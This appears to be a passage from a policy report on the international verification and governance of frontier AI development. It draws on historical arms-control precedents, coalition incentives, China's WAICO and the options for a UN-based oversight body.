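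Rival states face a worse version of this conflict. An inspector may need access to a model's weights to confirm that it complies with a rule, but the host can't risk letting a rival copy them. A rival could also use a list of data centres to choose military targets. Inspections have to reveal enough to reassure the other side without leaving the host less safe than it would be without them, and for some activities there may be no level of access that does both.

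Some information is less sensitive than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though the bases were targets. To check weights and algorithms without revealing them, Baker and colleagues suggest using computers that both sides have examined and secured. The host would load its confidential data, the inspector would run a test, and the computer would output only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing of this general kind with Anthropic, but current chips are probably not secure enough to resist a hostile state.

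Short answers also keep competitors from learning how close the race is, but they make accusations harder to judge. If a computer reports that a Chinese model has failed a secret test, China will say the test was faulty, and other governments will have little evidence for deciding who is right.

### When models need less compute

Most proposed agreements count compute because chips and data centres are easier to find than ideas. But researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the amount needed for some dangerous capability halves every year. A capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years, and about four months later it would take fewer than 10,000, the size below which satellite images become unreliable for finding data centres. More efficient chips would shorten this time, because the same work would draw less power.

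An oversight body could lower its limit each year to keep up, but it would then have many more places to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that as the limit fell, tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would still be feasible, but finding hidden sites would not.

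Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability forever. They think verification should cover the most advanced systems, so that governments understand each new danger and can prepare defences before it spreads. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production, or even large experiments with new algorithms, but both would be costly. This approach would achieve less than a permanent ban, but it is consistent with the argument for pacing AI development.

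### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy. American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, then drafted a plan for it. They doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants run by rival governments, because the same plants could produce fuel or bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, so that anyone else caught operating one would obviously be breaking the rules.

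President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it stricter. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that violators must face swift and certain punishment, and that no country should be able to escape it by using its veto in the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

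Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. Arrangements for control would come later, and the veto would stay.

Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In either case, the Americans would still have known how to make a bomb.

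The dispute over the veto was also about trust. The United States could count on most votes in the UN of 1946, so Soviet leaders saw an authority they could not veto as one Washington would control. Dean Acheson, who had led the committee behind the original draft, thought Baruch's language on punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly rule out Soviet agreement.

On 30 December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed Soviet consent. The Soviet Union never gave it, and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

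The plan's failure is good evidence that the order of steps can block an agreement, but a better order might not have saved the plan. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and historians disagree about whether either government was ready to accept terms the other could also accept.

Checking compliance would be easier in some respects for AI than it was for nuclear weapons in 1946. Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on AI, so both have something to give up, and they could do it in small, matching steps. Each might shut down a tenth of its training compute, let inspectors confirm it, then shut down the next tenth. Either could switch its chips back on if the other cheated, so misplaced trust would do less harm than if it had destroyed an arsenal. Each side can also observe the other's territory by satellite, which was impossible in 1946.

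In other respects AI is harder to oversee. The Americans had about nine bombs in 1946, all in government hands, whereas millions of AI chips belong to private companies that use them for ordinary business. An international authority could hardly own them all. A government can also dismantle a bomb in front of witnesses, but it can't prove it has deleted every copy of a model. The veto also remains, and it now protects both leading competitors.

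### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 without any inspectors. A country that suspected another of breaking the ban could consult that country or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Negotiators had reasons to accept a treaty without verification, which seemed better than no treaty. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Inspectors would also have struggled to tell weapons work from vaccine work, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for either. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them when the country had nuclear ones.

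The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that appeared to be civilian. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth and said so publicly in 1980, but could not prove it.

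The proof came from people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes. He defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's size. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed, and American and Russian scientists who visited the city that year found that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory. By then the Soviet Union had violated the convention for as long as it had been a party to it.

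Governments later tried to add inspections. After more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose the secrets of American companies and biological defence programmes. The conflict between openness and secrecy blocked verification even after governments knew that the lack of inspections had allowed violations.

The United States did not return to making biological weapons when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. American officials didn't think they needed the weapons, so Soviet cheating gave them little reason to follow. This makes the case weak evidence that restraint on AI could survive without verification. Many officials in Washington and Beijing think they need the best AI, and they would be much less likely to hold back if they suspected the other side of cheating.

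At present, frontier AI development is easier to check than biological weapons work. Fermenters are cheap and common, whereas a frontier developer needs scarce chips, a lot of power and buildings that are visible in satellite images. Once inside, an inspector would face the same difficulty as with biology, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. A secret AI project could also do its damage sooner. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for almost twenty years without giving the country a decisive advantage, but a few months might be enough in an AI race sped up by recursive self-improvement.

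AI is easier to inspect than biology, but this advantage will shrink as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. If a small company could eventually train one in an ordinary building, inspectors would have as much trouble finding the building as they would finding a weapons laboratory among vaccine factories. Governments that want an agreement they can check therefore have a reason to start negotiating while the most dangerous work still needs enormous data centres.

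## Why would more countries join?

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier development today, and two countries are easier to inspect than a hundred. Anyone arguing for a larger membership therefore has to explain what other countries would add and why they would accept rules meant mainly to restrain those two.

### What countries outside the race control

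Some of these countries make things that frontier developers depend on. Taiwan has TSMC, which makes chips, and the Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-making machines, so inspectors who wanted to track chips from the factory would need both governments' help.

Other countries host data centres where Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double, to a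 year or more, if it lost this access entirely. If so, about half of Moonshot's speed has depended on countries with no frontier developer of their own. The sources were anonymous, though, and a licence requirement may not cut off all access.

The United States controls exports of the chips, so it did not need the host countries' consent for this rule. But if a host country filled its data centres with Chinese chips, American export law would not apply to them, and only the host's own government could enforce a limit.

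Countries with neither chip factories nor large data centres matter less today, but developers could move to them if the United States and China adopted strict rules and dangerous models came to need less compute. These countries would also suffer from a disaster without having shared in the profits. Their participation can also make the rules look legitimate. Most countries had no part in the AI initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined, and they could easily see a limit written by the two leading powers as a way of keeping everyone else behind.

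An oversight body therefore needs perhaps a dozen or two suppliers and hosts soon. It can wait longer for the rest.

### The free-rider problem

A country can enjoy the safety that an agreement brings without joining it. Suppose 100 countries outside the race are deciding whether to join. Each country that joins loses 3 units of benefit, because it has to admit inspectors and turn away developers looking for a refuge. Its membership also makes the world safer, which is worth 10 units, but all 100 countries share that benefit equally, so it gets only 0.1. Joining therefore leaves it 2.9 units worse off, whatever the others do. Yet if all 100 joined, each would gain 10 units and lose 3, leaving it 7 units better off than if none had joined.

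To overcome this, an inducement has to be worth more than 2.9 to each country, and countries that stay out must not be able to get it.

A reward worth 3 is enough to persuade even the first country to join, but the sponsors have to provide it up to 100 times. Trade penalties are cheaper for the sponsors, but their effect depends on how many countries have already joined. If an outsider loses 0.1 for each member that refuses to trade with it, ten members can impose a loss of only 1, and outsiders stay out. Thirty members can impose a loss of 3, which makes joining the better choice. Adding a reward worth 2 reduces the number of members needed from 30 to ten, so the two inducements work better together.

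Real countries differ, and the last holdouts may be the hardest to win over. Once 99 countries have adopted the rules, a developer that wants to escape them has only one country left to move to and will pay a great deal to operate there. The trade penalty on that country has grown to 9.9 by then, but a company that expects to win an enormous prize could afford to pay the country more than the penalty takes away.

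### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known example of countries accepting limits in exchange for technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let IAEA inspectors check their civilian nuclear work. In return, they received a promise of access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. All parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, also agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

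Countries have kept the first promise better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

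It is hard to say how much of this success the bargain explains. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because American forces protected them, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. A country that renounced advanced AI might want similar protection, but nobody is offering it.

Sharing the technology also risked spreading weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use before the treaty existed. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Then in 2008 the main exporting countries agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, a reward meant for countries that promised not to build nuclear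 weapons, even though India had never joined the treaty.

The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain least well. They have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but none of the five has disarmed. In 2017 most of the world's countries, 122 in all, voted out of frustration for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain does not transfer easily to AI. Countries that joined the treaty gave up weapons that some of them could have built, while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. Most countries couldn't build a frontier AI model, so they would mainly be promising not to host or supply one. The United States and China would have to accept the main restrictions. An agreement that let those two continue and stopped everybody else would repeat the unequal treatment that is the treaty's most resented feature, and would leave the AI race as it was.

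### Sharing the benefits of AI

Many governments want access to AI more than protection from it, so a body that offers only safety would not give them what they want most. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, with 143 co-sponsors, according to Lingua Sinica. Access was also a recurring theme at the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026. In the consultations for the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

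Under benefit-sharing, members of an agreement receive some of the benefits of AI in return for keeping the agreement's rules. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish sharing resources such as compute, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. These forms differ in how well they could keep members in an agreement.

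| What members get | Can they lose it by breaking the rules? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model that runs in another country | Yes, at once | They depend on that country |
| A copy of a model's weights | No | Anyone can remove its safeguards |
| Chips and data centres | Partly, since suppliers can stop repairs and deliveries | They could use them for forbidden training |
| A share of AI revenue | Yes, future payments | The sponsors may stop paying |

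Remote access to a model looks like the best inducement, because the country never gets the weights and the provider can cut it off if it cheats. But the provider can also cut it off for its own reasons. The US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and Brookings reports that many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, now want assurances that they will keep their access to American models. Few governments would accept lasting restrictions in return for access that another government could withdraw at any time. An agreement could reduce this fear by allowing a provider to cut off a member only after the oversight body had found a violation.

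*AI 2040 Plan A* proposes publishing algorithms openly. This would help every country that had the chips to use them, whether or not it had joined. Open publication might calm the leading competitors, but it would give other countries no reason to join.

Sharing benefits with countries that join also does less to slow the leaders than an agreement between developers to share the prize would. If a country isn't racing, sharing benefits with it can stop developers from moving there to avoid oversight, or secure its cooperation as a supplier, but an American company still gains as much as before by beating a Chinese one.

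### Trade conditions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes making access to markets depend on good regulation.

1. An international organisation sets minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. It certifies whole countries or other jurisdictions, and leaves each of them to license and inspect its own companies.
3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places.
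4. Members can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those places.

The third condition is broader than a ban on importing AI systems. A car company in an uncertified country could lose foreign customers because it had designed its cars with local AI. That would give the company a reason to lobby its government for better rules.

One precedent for the scheme is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks elsewhere become wary of a listed country, so its government has a strong reason to improve its laws even though the task force can't fine anyone.

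Such a scheme addresses the free-rider problem directly, because countries that stay out lose customers. It would be hard to run, though, because a customs officer can't see which AI system helped design a car. Countries with honest governments but few technical staff might fail the test without help. The scheme also leaves out military AI projects, which rival states have most reason to fear.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging case of penalties and rewards working together. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. It also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to pay those countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually followed. But companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals,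 and some expected to profit from them, while an AI developer told to stop training its next model has nothing comparable to sell instead.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has made the largest new attempt to recruit countries outside the race. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). WAICO is independent of the UN, although the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony.

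Eight more countries had signed by the end of July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Malaysia and Vietnam. The United States, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and every member of the European Union, including the Netherlands, are absent. China is therefore the only member with developers near the frontier, and WAICO has little control over the supply of the most advanced chips. Some members could host AI data centres. Malaysia, for instance, has a large and growing data-centre industry.

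By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). China had become the first to ratify the agreement three days earlier, in a vote reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

China offers members training, technology and a say in the rules. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes plans for about 5,000 training places and points to the appeal of Chinese models that anyone can download and run cheaply. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová says that abrupt changes in American policy may make China seem the steadier partner.

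But countries can get much of this without joining. Anyone can download the open models, and China plans to provide the training places through regional bodies such as the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. Blablová thinks WAICO mostly looks like a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. If so, countries are probably joining for goodwill, influence and the hope of better terms later, and because membership requires so little of them.

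China may soon restrict foreign access to its AI models. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. If China restricted downloads but exempted WAICO members, other countries would have a real incentive to join, but China would lose some of the goodwill it has earned by offering free models.

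WAICO has no power to restrain developers. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through its founding agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes include addressing AI risks together, and its functions include coordinating rules and technical standards, sharing good practice and matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it. None of these functions would let it inspect a data centre, license a model or punish a company. The agreement also covers only civilian AI, so even a much stronger WAICO would not cover military laboratories. Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day produce binding rules, but they would not bind American developers.

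WAICO might still improve safety modestly. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If members agreed on a safety test for the models they use, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to pass it. That would make their models safer, though it would not slow any developer down.

WAICO is thus good evidence that dozens of governments will quickly join an AI organisation that promises them technology and asks for little. Nobody has asked these governments to accept inspections or turn away a profitable data centre, so WAICO is almost no evidence that they would.

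### Rival clubs

The United States is recruiting countries too, through Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories.

In November the United States and eight partners agreed on a narrower pact to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported it, citing the Financial Times. The pact brings together a few countries to guard technology, whereas WAICO attracts many by spreading it. A small group of suppliers could do far more than WAICO to limit a developer's access to chips. But the pact as reported is directed at China and puts no limit on what American companies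 may build, so it could slow China while reassuring the United States that it can keep going.

Participants in the Brookings dialogue worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would make people see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. Clubs like these could entrench the race in two ways. First, each sponsoring government may interpret the other's recruiting as preparation for a long struggle, which would worsen the security dilemma. Second, sponsors that compete for members have a reason to ask less of them. If one club offers AI with inspections and the other offers it without, a government that dislikes inspections would choose the second.

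Countries can join both blocs, though, as Kazakhstan has done with WAICO and Pax Silica. On 2 September, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the statement as the beginnings of an American answer to WAICO. Countries with ties to both blocs could later help connect them, or they could keep collecting benefits from both while promising little to either.

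### Many members or strict rules?

The more countries that have to agree on a rule, the weaker it is likely to be. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argued that countries often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the countries would have done anyway. A treaty with many members and perfect compliance can therefore be one that demands little of them.

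WAICO's voting system shows how the number of members can affect who controls an organization. Its council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. At least two thirds of all members must attend, which is 26 out of 38, so as few as 18 votes could carry a decision. An oversight body with the same system could let countries without frontier developers outvote those with them. This might produce strict rules, but the United States and China would be unlikely to accept them. If each of the two had a veto instead, other countries might doubt that their membership mattered much.

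Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by giving countries different duties. Countries with frontier developers would accept the limit on speed and the most intrusive checks. Countries that host large data centres would report them, and those that make chips would report chip sales. All other countries would promise only to turn away developers fleeing the rules, and would get access to AI in return. The strict rules would then apply to few enough countries that they could bargain seriously, and the body could add members without renegotiating the limit each time.

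A small, strict agreement that later grows is probably more useful than a large, weak one that is meant to become strict. Thirty-eight countries that joined to get technology may resist any change that makes it harder to get. A strict agreement among a few countries at least restrains those countries from the start, and they can use access and trade to attract the rest.

### Could middle powers act first?

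Under some proposals, other countries would act without waiting for the United States and China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement among middle powers, countries such as Canada, Japan and Germany that have considerable wealth and expertise but are not leading the race. Members would renounce superintelligence, check on one another and put economic pressure on countries outside the agreement. The hope is that this pressure would grow as more countries joined, until even the superpowers preferred to join.

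One objection is that middle powers lack leverage. Their companies and public services increasingly depend on American or Chinese models, and a government that threatens its supplier may be the first to suffer. In the example with 100 countries, a trade penalty from ten members is too small to persuade even an ordinary outsider to join, and the United States and China have far larger markets and far more reason to resist.

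Chip supplies are the exception. After six months without chip deliveries, a lab that had expected its compute to double every six months, as in Gan's model, would have half the compute it had planned for. After a year, it would have a quarter. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could seriously disrupt any developer's plans if they acted together.

Middle powers' strongest leverage over the AI race is their role in the chip supply chain. So far it has served only the American side, and they are unlikely to use it against both the United States and China. Taiwan depends on American support against China, and Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington has influence over where they are sold. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure, and has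 never tried anything similar against the United States.

Middle powers could do more by preparing for an agreement than by trying to force one. They could require large data centres on their territory to report who is using them, test inspections there, and agree not to take in developers that leave another country to escape its rules. These steps would not slow an American or Chinese company at home, but they would give Washington and Beijing tested methods to adopt and less reason to fear that a developer they restrained would move abroad.

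## Should the body be part of the United Nations?

Nearly every country already belongs to the United Nations, so an oversight body there would not have to recruit its members one at a time. The UN also has two AI bodies, but neither can inspect a data centre or give orders to a developer. To affect the race, the UN would have to build a much stronger body.

### What the UN has now

In August 2025 the General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member countries has one vote, adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution created a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI, so neither covers the work of a military laboratory, however dangerous that work is.

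The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess evidence and leave policy to others. They wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and published it on 1 July 2026. The panel's *Preliminary Report* gives as its central warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to govern AI well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

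The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, security, human rights and children. None is devoted to competition between developers or states, and the UN's summary of the report does not mention it. The panel could still cover competition in one of the short briefs it plans to publish on fast-moving issues between its annual reports. A careful review would be useful because the evidence that competition makes developers less safe is thin. But the panel can't compel companies to hand over their records, so it would face the same shortage of evidence as everyone else.

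The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The United Nations says the meeting is for discussing international cooperation, sharing good practice and holding open discussions. Governments can use it to compare their rules and look for common ground, but they cannot pass binding rules there. They will meet again in New York in May 2027.

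The three scholars also compared delegations' statements in Geneva. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Many delegations called for some coordination of rules but said very little about where governments should meet to stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. If most governments regarded the UN as the place to restrain the race, more of them would probably have said so.

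Even these modest bodies took time. The UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel in its final report, and the panel published its first report about 21 months later. In Gan's scenario, the whole dangerous period lasts only 18 months at full speed.

### What legal form could a stronger body take?

Governments that wanted a body with real powers could choose among four legal forms.

| Form | Example | How governments create it | Whom its rules can bind |
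|---|---|---|---|
| Organ of the General Assembly | UN Environment Programme | A vote in the Assembly | Almost nobody outside the UN itself |
| Specialised agency | International Civil Aviation Organization | A treaty, then an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council | Countries that join |
| Autonomous agency linked to the UN | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A treaty, then an agreement with the UN | Countries that join and accept inspections |
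| Separate treaty | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | A treaty, with or without a link to the UN | Countries that join |

The General Assembly could create its own organ over American objections, because no country has a veto there. In February 2026, for example, it appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. But the Assembly can do little more than make recommendations to governments, so the United States could refuse a request to open its data centres.

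The other forms all start with a treaty, which binds only the countries that accept it. Other countries could create a treaty body against American wishes, but its rules would not bind the United States. They did this with the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty the United States voted against in 1998. Two-thirds of the Senate normally has to approve a treaty before the United States can join it. A president can avoid the Senate by making a less formal agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Putting a body inside the UN would therefore give it no extra legal power over the United States or China. It could make inspectors seem more neutral and give them a direct route to the Security Council.

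The IAEA comes closest to what most people mean by an international inspectorate. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957.

1. Inspectors check nuclear material under an agreement with the country concerned.
2. If they find a problem, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 countries.
3. The board decides what to do, usually by a simple majority. No country has a veto.
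4. If the board finds that the country has broken its obligations, it reports this to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can cut off the agency's own technical help, but only the Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions.

In February 2006 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions that December.

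An AI agency could copy much of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's board keeps seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and a similar rule would guarantee the United States and China a place without giving either a veto. The inspections would need more changes, because the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, let the IAEA inspect only civilian sites that they have chosen to offer. Under the same arrangement, an AI agency could inspect other countries but would have no right to inspect sites that the two countries in the race chose not to offer.

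Membership is a further difficulty, because Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced AI chips, does not belong to the UN. China regards Taiwan as a province and would oppose its entry into any UN agency. The IAEA nevertheless inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a member, and the World Trade Organization, which is outside the UN system, admitted it as a "separate customs territory". A body based on its own treaty would have more freedom to make a similar arrangement than a specialised agency would.

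### How the veto would affect enforcement

The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. To impose sanctions, it needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A member involved in a dispute has to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but it can vote on sanctions against itself. If inspectors caught an American company training a forbidden model and the other 14 members all voted for sanctions, the United States could veto them, and China could do the same for a Chinese company.

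The United States has used its veto in this way before. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that American support for rebels in Nicaragua had broken international law. Eleven members of the Council voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply, and the United States vetoed it. Other countries can't abolish the veto, because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members. Baruch's 1946 proposal to suspend the veto for atomic violations failed.

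The Security Council veto is less damaging to oversight than it looks. Sanctions would probably not force either rival to stop, even without a veto. The main penalty for cheating would be the other country's return to racing, which needs no Security Council vote. That country does need a reliable finding that its rival has cheated, and a treaty can protect the fact-finding from a veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections hard to block. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty body's 41-member executive council (at least 31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. No country has ever demanded such an inspection, possibly because governments fear being inspected in return.

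The Security Council could do more about countries outside the race. Suppose an American developer escaped a limit by moving to a small country that had never accepted it. The United States and China would both want to stop the developer. The Council could then order every UN member to stop supplying the developer with chips, and it has imposed similar sanctions on North Korea since 2006. But agreement among the permanent members may not last. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the North Korean sanctions.

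So UN enforcement would be strongest against the countries least able to build a dangerous system. It would help with the fifth step of the argument for oversight, which concerns places a developer might flee to, but would help little with the fourth, which depends on restraining those leading the race.

### The case for the UN

Universal membership makes the UN useful for recruiting host and supplier countries, which would have more reason to accept a limit they had helped to write. A government might also let a UN inspector into a data centre that it would never open to an American or Chinese official.

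Poorer countries would have a real voice, at least in the General Assembly. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, and 129 votes are enough for a two-thirds majority even if all 193 countries vote. These countries would suffer from a disaster they had no part in causing, which is a strong argument for letting them help decide how much risk is acceptable. But because they could outvote the United States and China, those two countries have a reason to keep any binding limit away from the Assembly.

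The UN can also change what governments expect of one another without binding them. In a stag hunt, each competitor holds back if it expects the others to, so a widely accepted standard could influence them even without enforcement. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), a United Nations University working paper, bases much of its case for a UN role on such norms.

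Hausenloy and Dennis started from the UN's weaknesses. Most safety expertise and compute belonged to a few private companies, mainly American. Researchers' tests could reveal some dangerous abilities in a model but could not prove that it was safe. No existing international organisation offered a design that governments could simply copy. Hausenloy and Dennis concluded that a UN body should concentrate on building norms and consensus rather than on technical regulation, and that this would give regulators time to acquire the skills they lacked.

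They described a more ambitious role than that of the present Global Dialogue. They wanted the UN to consult countries on how much global risk from AI was acceptable, submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny, and advocate a halt to dangerous research. The UN could begin all of this without a new treaty, although companies would have to cooperate with the scrutiny.

Nuclear testing offers some support for their approach. In 1996 the General Assembly voted 158 to 3 to adopt a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States and China have only signed it. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon. The norm against testing was one reason. Another was that the older nuclear powers had already learned a great deal from more than 2,000 tests. A norm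 against certain AI training runs would be much easier to break in secret, because seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion but a training run gives off no such signal.

### The case against the UN

The UN's size makes agreement difficult. Its members often look for consensus, because a rule that passes without the countries it is meant to restrain achieves little. Suppose each government independently has a 1% chance of blocking a proposal. Two governments would have a 98% chance of agreeing, the 21 members of the G20, a group of large economies, would have an 81% chance, and all 193 UN members would have a 14% chance. Real governments tend to block proposals in groups, so the true odds could be better, but a single determined government can still hold up everyone else.

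Waiting for consensus also rewards delay. A country that is catching up could prolong the talks while it trained its next model, without having to reject anything. Negotiators could set a deadline, but they would then need another forum if it passed without agreement.

The UN's lack of technical capacity seems a weaker objection than it did in 2023. The IAEA had no inspectors when it opened, and it built its expertise over decades. An AI body could start faster by borrowing people from national institutes and from evaluators such as METR, though it would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more than the UN. More funding could solve much of this hiring problem, but it would not resolve the United States' distrust of the UN.

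### What governments want

The United States is the main obstacle to a strong UN body. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his country rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In January 2026 the Trump administration said it would withdraw from 66 international organisations, many of them part of the UN. When Trump met Xi at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

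But the same administration has made several arrangements on AI with China since September. It seems to object more to answering to an international organisation than to making agreements. That makes a bargain between the two governments more likely than a UN agency, at least until Trump's term ends in 2029.

China has been friendlier to the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. None of this commits China to admitting inspectors, and China risks little by offering to discuss a UN institution while the United States is certain to reject one. China also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is outside the UN and has no power over developers. An offer to declare China's largest data centres if the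 United States did the same would be much better evidence that it wants real oversight.

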